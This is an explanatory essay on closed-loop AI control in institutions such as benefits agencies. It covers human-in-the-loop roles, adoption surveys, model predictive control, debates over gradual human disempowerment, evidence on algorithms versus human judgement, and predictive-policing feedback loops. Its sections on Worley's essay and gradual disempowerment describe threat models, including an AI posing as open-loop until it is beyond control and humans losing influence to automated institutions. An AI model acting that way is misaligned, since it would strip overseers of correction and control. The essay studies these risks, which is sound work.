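# Closed-loop AI control of institutional processes: its hazards and the place of human oversight

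## What a closed loop is and how an institution can run as one

An institutional process is a repeated procedure by which an organisation makes decisions about people or resources, such as paying benefits, granting loans, hiring staff or choosing which restaurants to inspect. It is under closed-loop AI control when a software system measures a situation, makes a decision, carries it out and uses the results to decide again, without needing a person at any step. The term "closed loop" comes from control engineering, the field behind thermostats and autopilots. Machine-learning models and AI agents have brought this kind of control into offices. Machine-learning models derive their decision rules from past data rather than from a programmer's instructions. AI agents use tools such as databases and email to carry out many steps toward a goal without instruction at each step.

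Organisations automate this way to decide faster, more cheaply and more consistently. The hazard is that a wrong decision can take effect, and influence later decisions, before anyone has looked at it. The usual remedy is human oversight, which ranges from a clerk approving every case to a committee reading an annual report. Whether oversight will catch a mistake depends largely on where in the loop the person is and where the mistake arises.

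### The parts of a loop

A heating system with a room thermostat has every part of a closed loop. A thermometer reads the temperature. The occupant chooses a target, say 20 °C, which engineers call the set point. A circuit compares the reading with the target and switches the boiler on if the room is too cold. The boiler warms the room, the thermometer takes a new reading, and the cycle repeats. In the terms used in lecture slides from the University of Illinois, the room is the plant (the system under control), the thermometer is the sensor, the circuit is the controller, the boiler is the actuator, and the rule that turns readings into boiler commands is the control law. Feedback is the path by which the boiler's effect on the room returns to the circuit through the thermometer.

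The circuit uses only the error, e = r − y, where r is the set point and y is the reading. With a set point of 20 °C and a reading of 18 °C, the error is 2 °C. A simple thermostat runs the boiler at full power whenever e is above zero, so the room temperature swings a little past the target in both directions. A more refined thermostat reduces these swings by supplying heat in proportion to the error, u = K × e, where u is the heat and K is a constant the designer chooses. Neither receives any information about why the room is cold, so each responds to an open window as it would to a hard frost that produced the same error.

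Suppose an ordinary benefits agency wants to reduce overpayments. The plant is its caseload: the claimants and the money paid to them. The sensors are data feeds such as claim forms, employers' payroll returns and bank records. The set point is a target that managers chose, such as keeping overpayments to at most 2% of spending. The controller is a model that gives each claimant a risk score from 0 to 100, and a rule that flags everyone above 80. The actuator is the payment system, which cuts a flagged claimant's payment and posts a letter demanding money back. The feedback is whether claimants repay, appeal or don't respond. The software records a repaid demand as a correct flag and retrains the model on these records every month. If measured overpayments are 3% of spending, it also lowers the threshold from 80 to 75 to flag more people.

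The agency's loop closely resembles the thermostat's, except in its sensor. A thermometer measures roughly what the occupant cares about. The agency cannot directly measure whether a person was entitled to the money. It has only records and the person's reaction to a letter. A claimant who pays a mistaken demand out of fear looks the same in the data as one who owed the money.

The inner loop is the cycle from record to score to cut to new record, in which software can deal with a case in seconds. The outer loop is the slower cycle in which people examine the inner loop's results and can change its goal, rules or model, or stop using it. In the agency, that might be a quarterly meeting of the managers who chose the 2% target. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. Operators reprogram the computer from time to time, and the computer closes the loop by itself in between. Monthly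 retraining that doesn't require human approval moves one of the outer loop's jobs, revising the model, into the inner loop.

### Open loops, closed loops and the cases between

According to a control textbook from Pearson, a closed-loop controller uses a measure of the output it is supposed to control to compute its next action, while an open-loop controller acts without one. A boiler on a timer is an open loop because it heats the house from six to eight whatever the temperature. The benefits agency would run an open loop if its software sent a review letter to every tenth claimant each January, regardless of the replies. A chapter summary on feedback from Caltech makes the same distinction by structure, with systems forming a closed loop when they connect in a cycle and an open loop when something breaks the cycle.

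Closing a loop can be useful. The timer heats the house even on a warm day, and an agency that ignored successful appeals would keep repeating its mistakes. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023), which applies the control vocabulary to machine-learning decisions, notes that closed-loop systems can have desirable properties that open-loop systems lack.

In practice, it is hard to separate open-loop systems from closed-loop ones. The essay *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* argues that AI which can improve itself through feedback is more dangerous than AI which needs a person to improve it, but it concedes that no physical system is truly open loop, because nobody can fully isolate its inputs from its outputs. Engineers approximate an open loop by making a machine ignore weak or unexpected signals. This is harder for institutions, because much of their feedback comes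 from how their decisions affect people. A loan decision, for example, can create feedback that the lender may not have designed. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) lists five things the decision can change: the applicant's real creditworthiness, the applicant's credit score, whether the bank is repaid, the data that go into the next model, and who applies for loans.

Two open-loop programs can also form a closed loop when connected. Suppose that one of the agency's programs scores claimants partly on their debts to the agency and cuts payments to those who score above a threshold, while a separate accounting program enters a debt whenever a cut goes through. Neither program uses any measure of its own results. When the two are connected, each cut adds a debt, which raises the claimant's score and makes another cut more likely. Two teams might build and test these programs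 separately, and each could truthfully describe its own as open loop.

Memory also makes it harder to tell an open loop from a closed one. The weights of a language model (the numerical parameters that training produces) may stay fixed for a year while an agent built on that model keeps notes on each case and reads them before its next decision. An inspector who examines only the model will find an open loop, even though the model and its notes together form a closed one. The essay author's reply to a reader grants that the distinction is binary in control theory but a matter of degree for such systems, which are more closed the more information flows back and the more they use it.

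Another reader of *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* objects that feeding outputs back into the input is not enough to make a closed loop. On this view, the loop also needs an evaluation of how well the output served some objective, and that evaluation must return to the input. A chatbot that takes in its own earlier sentences before producing the next one is only autoregressive, which means it predicts each piece of text from the pieces before it. It receives no signal about whether the earlier sentences served an objective.

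The objection fits the thermostat, whose circuit responds only to the error. It would exclude the two connected programs, since neither compares anything with the 2% target, whereas Caltech's definition requires only a cycle. The broader definition is safer for an institution, because a cycle without a target can still push a claimant deeper into debt, and an agency that searched only for loops with objectives would overlook it. But the objection is important because software that adjusts itself to close the gap between 3% and 2% will favour whatever reduces the measured figure. The choice of target and the way of measuring it then matter as much as any single decision.

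### Deciding, acting and learning

An agency that says it has automated its compliance work may have automated the decision, the action or the learning, each of which can be automated without the others. The decision is automated when software, rather than an officer, concludes that a claimant was overpaid. The action is automated when the payment system cuts the payment because of that conclusion. The learning is automated when the outcomes change the model or the threshold without anyone choosing the change.

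A tax office that automatically charges a fixed penalty for every late return runs an open loop, because it has automated the decision and the action but no learning. If a recruitment model retrains each week on the candidates managers liked but only ranks new applicants, the learning is automated while people still make the decisions and carry them out.

OECD's *Agentic AI Hub* (2026) describes a real case near the cautious end, a German federal programme launched in March 2026 that pairs 17 municipalities with ten start-ups in 18 pilot projects. Their tasks include housing benefit and naturalisation. The agents check applications for completeness, request missing documents, analyse documents and prepare proposals for official decisions. The stated aim is to support employees rather than replace them. But requesting a document is already a small action, and a mistaken request could delay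 a family's housing benefit.

A loop is fully closed when software does all three. The learning can be as simple as moving a threshold or adding the result of one decision to a file used for the next. An organisation that never retrains its model may therefore still be running a closed loop.

### People in, on and over the loop

A human in the loop must approve each decision before it takes effect. In the benefits agency, the system could not cut a payment until an officer approved it. A human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can step in. The agency's system would then cut payments automatically, and an officer watching a live display could halt the cuts. A human over the loop sets the goals and limits and reviews the results in aggregate. The agency's managers would have this role if they chose the 2% target, capped the size of any cut and read the monthly totals. Process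 manufacturing uses a similar arrangement. A commenter on *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* notes that closed-loop controllers that use neural networks have run in such plants since the mid-1990s, within fixed limits on how far and how fast they may change a setting.

An institution can combine these arrangements, for example by requiring a signature for large cuts and only monthly review for small ones. Where people are only over the loop, nobody looks at a claimant's individual case before their payments stop.

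Phrases such as "human in the loop" cause confusion partly because they come from different fields. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) identifies three uses that have merged in current discussion of AI agents. In aviation, the human in the loop is an operator who must prevent unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions. A 2012 Human Rights Watch report sorted such weapons by whether a human must start the action, may abort it or plays no part, and called these in, on and out of the loop. In machine learning, the human supplies feedback or labels for training. This last sense can mislead in a contract or press release, because a company whose staff label training data can truthfully claim a human in the loop even if nobody ever approves a decision.

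Regulators have begun to use finer scales. FindKnowDo's *FCA Review Charts AI's Reshaping of UK Retail Financial Services* reports on an independent review for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how British financial firms treat their customers. The review describes five roles for the person: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The approver roughly corresponds to a human in the loop, and the observer roughly to a human on the loop. The scale has no separate role for whoever sets the AI's limits.

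### How far institutions have gone

By late 2026 governments were mostly using AI systems that assist people, but were preparing for systems that act. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has set up a working group of officials on agentic AI in government. The group's *Governing with agentic AI*, published by the OECD in September 2026, describes a shift from tools that answer questions and support decisions to systems that pursue goals with more autonomy. A person sets the goal and the boundaries rather than directing each step, which puts that person over the loop. The officials, who write for themselves and not for the OECD, expect real value from such systems but think that capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them.

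OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that 35 of 36 member countries used AI somewhere in government in 2025, and 27 used it in public services. Staff used generative AI, the kind that produces text, mostly to draft, search and summarise. Only 14 of the 36 countries required a risk assessment before deployment. Only 11 reported carrying out audits afterwards, although such audits are one of the simplest forms of outer loop.

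In the UK, 1% of businesses and 10% of large ones used automated decision-making in 2024, according to *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment from the data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. The UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026), with interviews from October 2025 to January 2026, gives 5% overall and 8% for large businesses. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the survey behind the 2024 figures asked every business that handled digital data, while the later one asked only those that also used AI. Since 41% of data-handling businesses used AI, the 5% is equivalent to about 2% of all data-handling businesses, not counting any that automate decisions without using AI.

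The same survey gives the closest figure for how many businesses use the learning step. Among businesses with automated decisions, 32% used data to develop, train or improve the system. These businesses make up well under 1% of those that handle data, and some may retrain the system only when an engineer chooses to.

The ICO qualifies such counts by noting that a decision is automated only if no person had a meaningful part in it, and that many organisations describe their systems as decision support or analytics instead. It infers that many systems retain some human involvement. Some of that involvement may be nominal, but a survey that relies on organisations' own labels can't show whether it is.

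Central government departments must publish, in a public register, details of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions with public effect or that deal directly with the public. The ICO reports that the register listed more than 100 systems in November 2025, including tools for detecting welfare fraud, scoring risk in Universal Credit (a means-tested benefit) and choosing tax investigations. The register includes both advisory and automatic tools, so its total is not a count of closed loops. The Department for Work and Pensions has estimated that its algorithms for detecting Universal Credit fraud could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31, so the invented agency's interest in a numerical target is fairly realistic.

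Finance is further along. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), based on a joint survey with the FCA, put the share of firms using AI at 75%. Some 55% of the AI uses in that survey involved a degree of automated decision-making, as the trade publication The Stack reported, and 2% of all uses were fully autonomous. (The ICO gives the 2% as a share of automated-decision uses only.)

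The October 2026 edition asked about agents, and 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire had deployed them, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Forty-six percent of firms used agents that execute actions within predefined rules, and 22% used agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents that start and complete actions with little real-time human involvement. This 2% is a share of firms, whereas the 2024 figure is a share of uses, so comparing them does not show that autonomy stayed the same. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% of firms expected to let agents execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers.

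The 46% deserves more attention than the 2%, because when an agent acts within fixed rules without asking first, the action is automated and often the decision is too. Whether the loop is closed depends on what happens to the results. The firms' controls on this were patchy. DIGIT reports that 94% had a firm-wide AI policy, set of principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems.

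## The general arguments for and against taking people out of the loop

British financial firms that make their AI agents wait for approval use staff time and delay customers. Whether approval is worth the time and delay depends on what people contribute to the loop. One argument for keeping people in it is that they supply judgement when a system needs improving. A broader argument is that institutions treat people well partly because they need them. One argument for taking people out is the seventy years of evidence that fairly simple statistical rules often predict better than trained professionals.

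### Improvement as an occasion for judgement

Gordon Seidoh Worley published *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, on 22 March 2024. The argument has four steps:

1. An open-loop system cannot revise its plan in the light of results, so it cannot make itself better at its goal.
2. Someone else therefore has to improve it.
3. That work gives a person an occasion to apply judgement about what people care about.
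4. A closed-loop system can improve by itself, so the occasion may never arise.

Worley concludes that open-loop AI is less likely than closed-loop AI to pose an existential threat, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. The essay compares a nuclear "dead hand", which launches missiles automatically, with a system in which a person must make the final decision to launch. The comparison doesn't quite fit, because that person approves an action but has no part in improving the system. An institution can lose human approval of actions while keeping human involvement in improving the system, or the reverse.

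The argument also applies to the invented benefits agency, although nobody's survival is at stake there. If the agency's software never retrained itself, somebody would have to call a meeting when overpayments reached 3% of spending to decide what to change, and somebody else at that meeting might ask why appeals had doubled. Software that retrains itself lowers the threshold for flagging a claimant from 80 to 75 overnight, without a meeting.

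An open-loop system needs outside help almost by definition, but the argument is weak where it assumes that a person who is present will exercise judgement. An engineer who sees only the 2% target will lower the threshold just as the software would. When the loop is closed, a manager or a law can still require review, but the process no longer depends on it, so a busy organisation can easily drop it.

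Worley proposes restricting AI that can change its own behaviour without a training process that includes a person. This would probably mean a moratorium on autonomous systems with no human in the loop, especially AIs that improve themselves or train other AIs. Worley guesses that this "perhaps makes us 20% safer". The essay includes no calculation behind the figure and no estimate of the risk the restriction would reduce, so the figure is best read as modest hope.

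The essay also concedes five problems. Three are difficulties in telling an open loop from a closed one, which would make it harder for a regulator to draw a line between them. The fourth is that a closed-loop AI could pass for an open-loop one until it was too well optimised for anyone to control. The fifth is that people will keep improving open-loop AIs, which can also become dangerous that way. This last problem weakens the argument most, because it means a person can be present at every improvement and still build something harmful.

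One reader called the proposal a non-starter because its safety comes mainly from crippling what AI can do. Worley accepted the description and replied that most AI safety policies work this way. On this view, a government might deliberately reduce AI capability for a marginal gain in safety.

### Why a furnace can run without approval

A moratorium on every autonomous system without a human in the loop would also cover a great deal of ordinary machinery. Jordan Reynolds, the commenter who described the neural-network controllers in process plants, makes this point in reply to Worley. Reynolds says most advanced plants use model predictive control, but gives no figures and only points to the patent record. The method is standard, though, and the way it works shows why a plant can run it without human supervision.

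Take a furnace that heats steel. At each step the controller uses a model of the furnace to predict how the temperature would respond to different fuel settings over, say, the next hour. It picks the sequence of settings with the lowest cost, applies only the first of them, takes a new reading and starts again. A typical cost is

J = Σ (r − ŷ)² + λ Σ (Δu)²

where r is the set point, ŷ is the predicted temperature at each future step, Δu is the change in the fuel setting from one step to the next, and λ is a constant that determines how heavily abrupt changes count. The controller must minimise J within hard limits. The fuel valve might have to stay between 20% and 80% open and move by no more than two percentage points a minute.

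These limits hold however wrong the model is. If a neural network badly mispredicts the temperature, the controller will choose a poor setting, but it can move the valve by at most ten points in five minutes, so an alarm or an operator has time to respond. Reynolds suggests that anyone writing rules about humans in the loop should start from this practice of limiting the rate, direction and size of each change.

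The furnace is safe partly because of its limits, but also because its operators can measure its state, agree on its target and predict how it will respond. All three are harder in a benefits office.

A furnace controller works with a state that can be measured. A thermocouple (an electrical thermometer) measures the furnace's temperature whether or not the controller has just made a mistake, and an operator can check it against a second one. The benefits office has no such instrument for measuring whether someone is entitled to benefits. Investigators could get much closer to the truth by examining a random sample of flagged and unflagged claims, but that takes weeks and brings people back into the loop.

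*An agreed target.* Steel needs a certain temperature to harden, and nobody in the plant benefits from a colder furnace. In a benefits office, people have conflicting interests in the target. Suppose the agency has 100,000 claimants, and lowering the threshold from 80 to 75 flags another 3,000, of whom 400 were overpaid and 2,600 were not. The 2% target takes account of the money recovered from the 400 but not of the effect on the 2,600.

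*Known dynamics.* Steel heats the same way from month to month, but claimants change their behaviour in response to the agency. Some stop reporting changes in their income, some find an adviser and appeal, and some who are entitled to money stop claiming it. Parliament may also change the rules. A model that described the caseload accurately in January can be wrong by June, partly because of what the agency did in between.

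*Bounded and reversible actions.* A furnace that runs ten degrees too hot usually cools down with little loss. The agency can refund a mistaken cut, but the refund doesn't undo an eviction that followed a missed rent payment. Still, limits are the part of furnace control that an office can copy most easily. It could cap automatic cuts at 5% of a payment, delay each one by 28 days and prevent the software from moving its threshold by more than a point a month.

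Some work in the same office meets all four conditions. Appointment-scheduling software can book a bad slot, but the claimant will notice at once and ask for another. So the conditions should be applied to individual tasks rather than whole institutions. They also aren't absolute. Reynolds lists self-driving cars and unmanned aircraft among existing closed loops, and their mistakes can kill people. Engineers evidently accept some irreversible actions when they can measure the system's state well and test the controller beforehand.

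Safety-critical industries have used a more systematic version of this exercise for decades. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI. The method treats a system as safe while it stays within defined bounds, called safety constraints, and an accident as a loss of control over those bounds. The analyst looks for faults in the controller's rule, its model of the process, the process itself, and the actuators, sensors and delays. One lesson of the method is that a hazard can arise even when every component does what its designers intended, as with the benefits agency's threshold change.

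Barrett and colleagues analyzed only a simple arrangement with one controller. They left for later work systems with several AI agents, systems that modify their own training process, and systems that nobody controls as a whole. An agency whose scoring and accounting programs belong to different teams may already be in that last group.

### Institutions that no longer need people

A well-bounded loop in one office could still contribute to a wider problem. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that if AI steadily replaced human work and thought across the economy, culture and the state, people could permanently lose influence over all three, even without a sudden takeover or any AI seeking power.

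Kulveit and colleagues start their argument by observing that large institutions mostly produce outcomes people want, though far from perfectly. They see two reasons for this. First, people steer institutions explicitly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Second, institutions depend on people's labour and cooperation, so institutions have a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

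If AI does the work, the dependence weakens, and so does explicit steering. A strike achieves little when the employer doesn't need the strikers. Where institutions already reward harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. Institutions also influence each other, so companies that profit from automation can spend the proceeds on lobbying for more of it. Eventually people cannot command resources or affect outcomes, which the paper calls disempowerment.

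Kulveit and colleagues consider how AI could affect the state's revenue, security forces and legal system. Governments that needed taxpayers, skilled workers and willing soldiers had reasons to provide schools and extend political rights. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the military. Taxes on AI profits could have the same effect as oil revenue. Police officers and soldiers can refuse orders, which limits what a government dares to ask of them, and automated forces would remove that limit. Human officials also use discretion when they apply the law.

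This last point bears most directly on institutional processes, and it doesn't depend on AI being superhuman. An officer who knows that a claimant is in hospital can hold back a demand for money. If forty officers think a new rule is cruel, they can complain, apply it slowly or talk to a journalist. Their reluctance is a form of feedback that no one designed, and an agency loses it when it automates their work. But discretion also allows prejudice and favouritism. Kulveit and colleagues grant that an automated state might have less petty corruption and better services, even as its citizens found it harder to influence.

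Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition makes it hard to stop taking people out of the loop. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that doesn't, and states face similar pressure from rival states. They recommend mandatory human oversight for critical decisions, but they expect such measures to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more value such a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it.

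The paper rests on history and reasoning and reports no measurements of disempowerment. It calls for such measurements, including the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount of money AI spends without supervision. The surveys of automated decision-making in British firms are a crude start on this work.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Economists respond to the claim that people will become unnecessary by arguing that there is always more useful work to do and that people can always trade their labour at some wage. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, accepts the principle in an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, but he thinks the trouble of employing people could exceed the value of their work. Few firms would hire twelve-year-olds at a dollar an hour, for example, even if the law allowed it. He expects that giving an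 important task to a person will eventually look irresponsible.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique posted online as rough notes, points out that humans would still own the capital even if they lost their wages. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to human owners, and governments can tax whatever AIs do earn. A small number of people would hold most of this wealth, so the critique predicts an extreme concentration of power among humans rather than everyone losing power. Its author thinks humans are about ten times less likely to lose all power while AI does what its operators want than to face either extreme concentration or a catastrophe from AI that doesn't do what its operators want.

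In the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit replied that property rights exist only while a state enforces them, so this answer relies more on the state just as its reasons to care about citizens weaken. He added that ownership on paper can become empty: English kings once controlled the customs revenue and could spend it, whereas today's tax authority collects in His Majesty's name and the king has little say. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power gradually and peacefully. Charles I was executed, and later kings gave up power with that example in mind, so the history fits a violent takeover at least as well as a slow drift.

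This dispute matters less than it seems for someone who depends on a benefits office, because both sides think most people could lose their influence over institutions. They disagree about whether a small elite would keep its influence.

The critique also argues that a gradual problem gives people time to study it and respond, and that they could ask capable AI advisers for warnings. Its author even thinks that refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned AI, one that reliably serves people's interests, could be a grave mistake, because people are selfish and often incompetent. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that capable AI advisers are the biggest reason for hope. He doubts that they will be enough, because nations have entered wars that everyone saw coming, and a government may not let citizens use an AI that helps them organise against it. He thinks it is unclear whether better advice would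 outweigh stronger competition in the long run.

*Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, an essay by another of the paper's authors, describes a pattern in these exchanges. When critics are told that people may lose economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute. When told that the state may stop responding, they point to democratic culture, and when told that culture may drift, they return to economics or government. Each answer is reasonable alone, but together they fail if needing people less weakens all three systems at once. The essay also raises the question of whom the AI advisers would serve, since companies and governments will have built them.

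A comment on the same essay objects that modern economies already support many people who neither work nor pay much tax, which would be difficult to explain if institutions supported people only because they needed them. This may be the hardest objection for a report on welfare to set aside. One plausible reply is that workers care about relatives who cannot work and still have the bargaining power to help them. But that would mean affection and political habit matter as well as usefulness. A state's starting point seems to matter too, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

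In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a different complaint, drawn from sociology. He argues that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse. They depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although people have always interpreted new technologies, organised against some of them and changed their course. He borrows a historian's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it.

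The complaint is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest, regulation and revolution, but mainly to explain why AI would weaken them. They give little attention to the possibility that a backlash comes early, while officials and workers still have leverage. But Jedlička claims only that his historical cases widen the range of plausible futures. He shows that resistance is likely, but not that it would succeed.

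### The case for automation

The record of human decision-makers gives reasons to doubt a premise of all these arguments, that human involvement is worth keeping. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compared how American officials and judges decided asylum claims. In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another granted it to 88%. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with white-sounding names drew about 50% more calls than equivalent ones with Black-sounding names.

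The comparison between experts and formulas goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which reviewed about twenty studies in which a clinician and a statistical rule had predicted the same thing, such as success in training or a return to crime. The rule did as well or better in nearly all of them. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, rules were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%. In the rest they were roughly equal, which still favours the rule when it costs less.

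Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models* (1979) that even a simple rule, adding up a few relevant facts with equal weights, often beat expert judgement. In one of his examples, judges predicted the grades of graduate students at the University of Illinois from ten pieces of information. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, where 1 would be perfect, compared with 0.60 for the equal-weight formula. People are good at choosing which facts matter but much worse at combining them the same way each time, which a formula always does.

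The best-known modern test is bail. American judges must decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and in New York they must by law consider the risk that the defendant will fail to return to court. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand New York City cases. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and more than half of those released then missed court. In a simulation, following the algorithm's ranking cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the jail population by up to 41.9% without increasing failures to appear. These gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities.

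Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court, so the researchers relied on the fact that cases reach judges roughly at random and some judges are more lenient than others. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, had the algorithm choose which of them to jail until it matched a stricter judge's jailing rate, and then compared its results with the stricter judge's. This makes the finding much stronger than an accuracy score would be. It is still a simulation of one measurable outcome, and a judge may care about other things, such as a defendant's children.

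People who can overrule an algorithm can do worse than the algorithm alone. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation and could depart from it. When they did, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, and the other 10% did better. Meehl had earlier given an example of when a person should overrule a formula. If the formula predicts a man's weekly trip to the cinema, anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. But decision-makers see such exceptions far more often than they occur.

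Algorithms don't always predict better than people. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts, predicted reoffending with about 65% accuracy. Groups of untrained people recruited online reached 67% from a short description of each defendant, but they were told after every answer whether they had been right. When Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment without that feedback, in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (2020), people were less accurate than the algorithms. Judges and benefit officers seldom get such prompt feedback, so human decision-makers can be in an open loop too.

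More recently, Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for real customer-service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI, or a choice between them. Compared with human interviews, AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more still employed after a month. The AI only gathered evidence, and human recruiters made the hiring decisions in every group.

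Speed is another argument for taking people out of the loop. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, describes a recent American revision of the limit on fine particles in the air, which took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation to change one number. He blames what he calls the capability-accountability trap. Governments need expertise to handle complex problems, but expertise makes their decisions hard for outsiders to follow, and the procedures added to keep them accountable slow government down without making it easier to understand.

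Caputo thinks AI might ease this trap if agencies used it to process claims and comments while courts and the public used it to question the resulting decisions. American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". Caputo wants agencies to keep a dossier on how they test, monitor and update each system. He also proposes a new legal process whenever an update in effect amends the rule the system applies. That would restore the occasion for judgement that Worley fears losing, without requiring a person to approve every case.

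### What the evidence has yet to settle

Most of the case for automation concerns only the decision. Meehl's formulas and the bail algorithm learned from past cases and made predictions while people ran the institutions. None of them cut a payment, recorded the response and retrained on it for a year. The evidence therefore supports using software to replace or guide an officer's prediction much more strongly than it supports closing the loop, where the system's own actions shape its data. A convincing test of a closed loop would randomly assign claims to software or officers, have independent investigators check a sample from both groups, and continue through several rounds of retraining.

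Worley's argument needs a different kind of evidence, because it assumes that people given the chance to exercise judgement will do so, and do so well. An agency could test this by counting how often its reviews change a goal, a rule or a model, and checking whether wrong decisions then become rarer. If reviews almost never change anything, removing them would do little harm, though improving them may be better. The poor results of most judges who overrode the bail algorithm give some reason to doubt the assumption, but those judges were second-guessing individual cases, not asking whether the algorithm had the right goal.

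The premise that institutions serve people because they need them is harder to test, since no state has yet done without its citizens' work. Researchers could look for smaller versions of the effect. They could compare how agencies treat groups with little economic or political power before and after automation, or check whether staff complaints used to stop harmful policies that now go through. A negative result would weaken the claim about officials' discretion, but it would be weak evidence about a future in which AI does most of the work. Duvenaud's question of whether coordination can keep up with competition may have no answer until that future is close.

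No amount of data will settle other disagreements. An experiment can show that a lower threshold catches 400 more overpayments and wrongly flags 2,600 people. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how much weight a wrongful demand should carry, and somebody has to choose that weight before the software can optimise anything.

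## How a system's actions distort the data it learns from

Even after a benefits agency decides how much weight to give a wrongful demand, it still has to count wrongful demands, and its own software affects the count. The software chooses which claimants to flag, officers investigate only those claimants, and the software retrains on what the officers find, so fraud by anyone else goes unrecorded. After a year, the data will show fraud mostly among the kinds of claimant the software flagged, whether or not most fraud occurs there.

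*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on such effects, defines a model feedback loop as a situation in which a model's training or validation data depend on decisions that followed from its earlier predictions. Developers hold back validation data to test the model. If the same decisions shaped both sets of data, a model can pass its test and still be wrong about the people the organisation never examined.

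### Predictive policing in Oakland

Predictive policing is the best-known example. Software divides a city into small squares and predicts from past records which squares will have the most crime. The police send patrols there, and whatever those patrols record goes into the next prediction.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac examined this loop in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They mapped drug crime in Oakland, California, from 2010 police records and compared it with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey and a synthetic population resembling the city's real one. Two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city, but estimated drug use was fairly even everywhere. Lum and Isaac then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a large American vendor, on the police records for each day of 2011. Its predictions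 would have exposed Black residents to targeted patrols at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at roughly the same rate.

Up to this point the algorithm had only reproduced a bias already in the records. To add feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed those extra crimes into later predictions. The gap between the predicted crime rate in targeted squares and the rate elsewhere then kept growing.

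Critics objected that PredPol didn't predict drug crime, and The Markup (2021), a news outlet that investigates technology, noted that the study used none of the company's actual predictions. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that drug crime was useful because a health survey offers an independent estimate of it. The loop doesn't depend on that estimate being right, because if extra patrols find extra crime, even perfectly representative records will become unrepresentative. This reply defends the mechanism well, but the 20% was an assumption, so the simulation can't show how strong the loop is in any real city.

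### Two districts with equal crime

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) works out where such a loop ends up. Its simplest model has one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the officer draws a ball at random, visits the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that colour to the urn. Crimes in the other district add no balls that day.

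Suppose the two districts have equal crime, but the records start at 55 for A and 45 for B because officers used to spend more time in A. To make the arithmetic easier, suppose there are 100 patrols a day and each has a one in ten chance of finding a crime. The police could divide the patrols in proportion to the records, or send all of them to the district with more records. On average, the records would grow like this:

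| Day | Proportional patrols: A and B | A's share | All patrols to the higher district: A and B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 and 45 | 55% | 55 and 45 | 55% |
| 1 | 60.5 and 49.5 | 55% | 65 and 45 | 59.1% |
| 10 | 110 and 90 | 55% | 155 and 45 | 77.5% |
| 90 | 550 and 450 | 55% | 955 and 45 | 95.5% |

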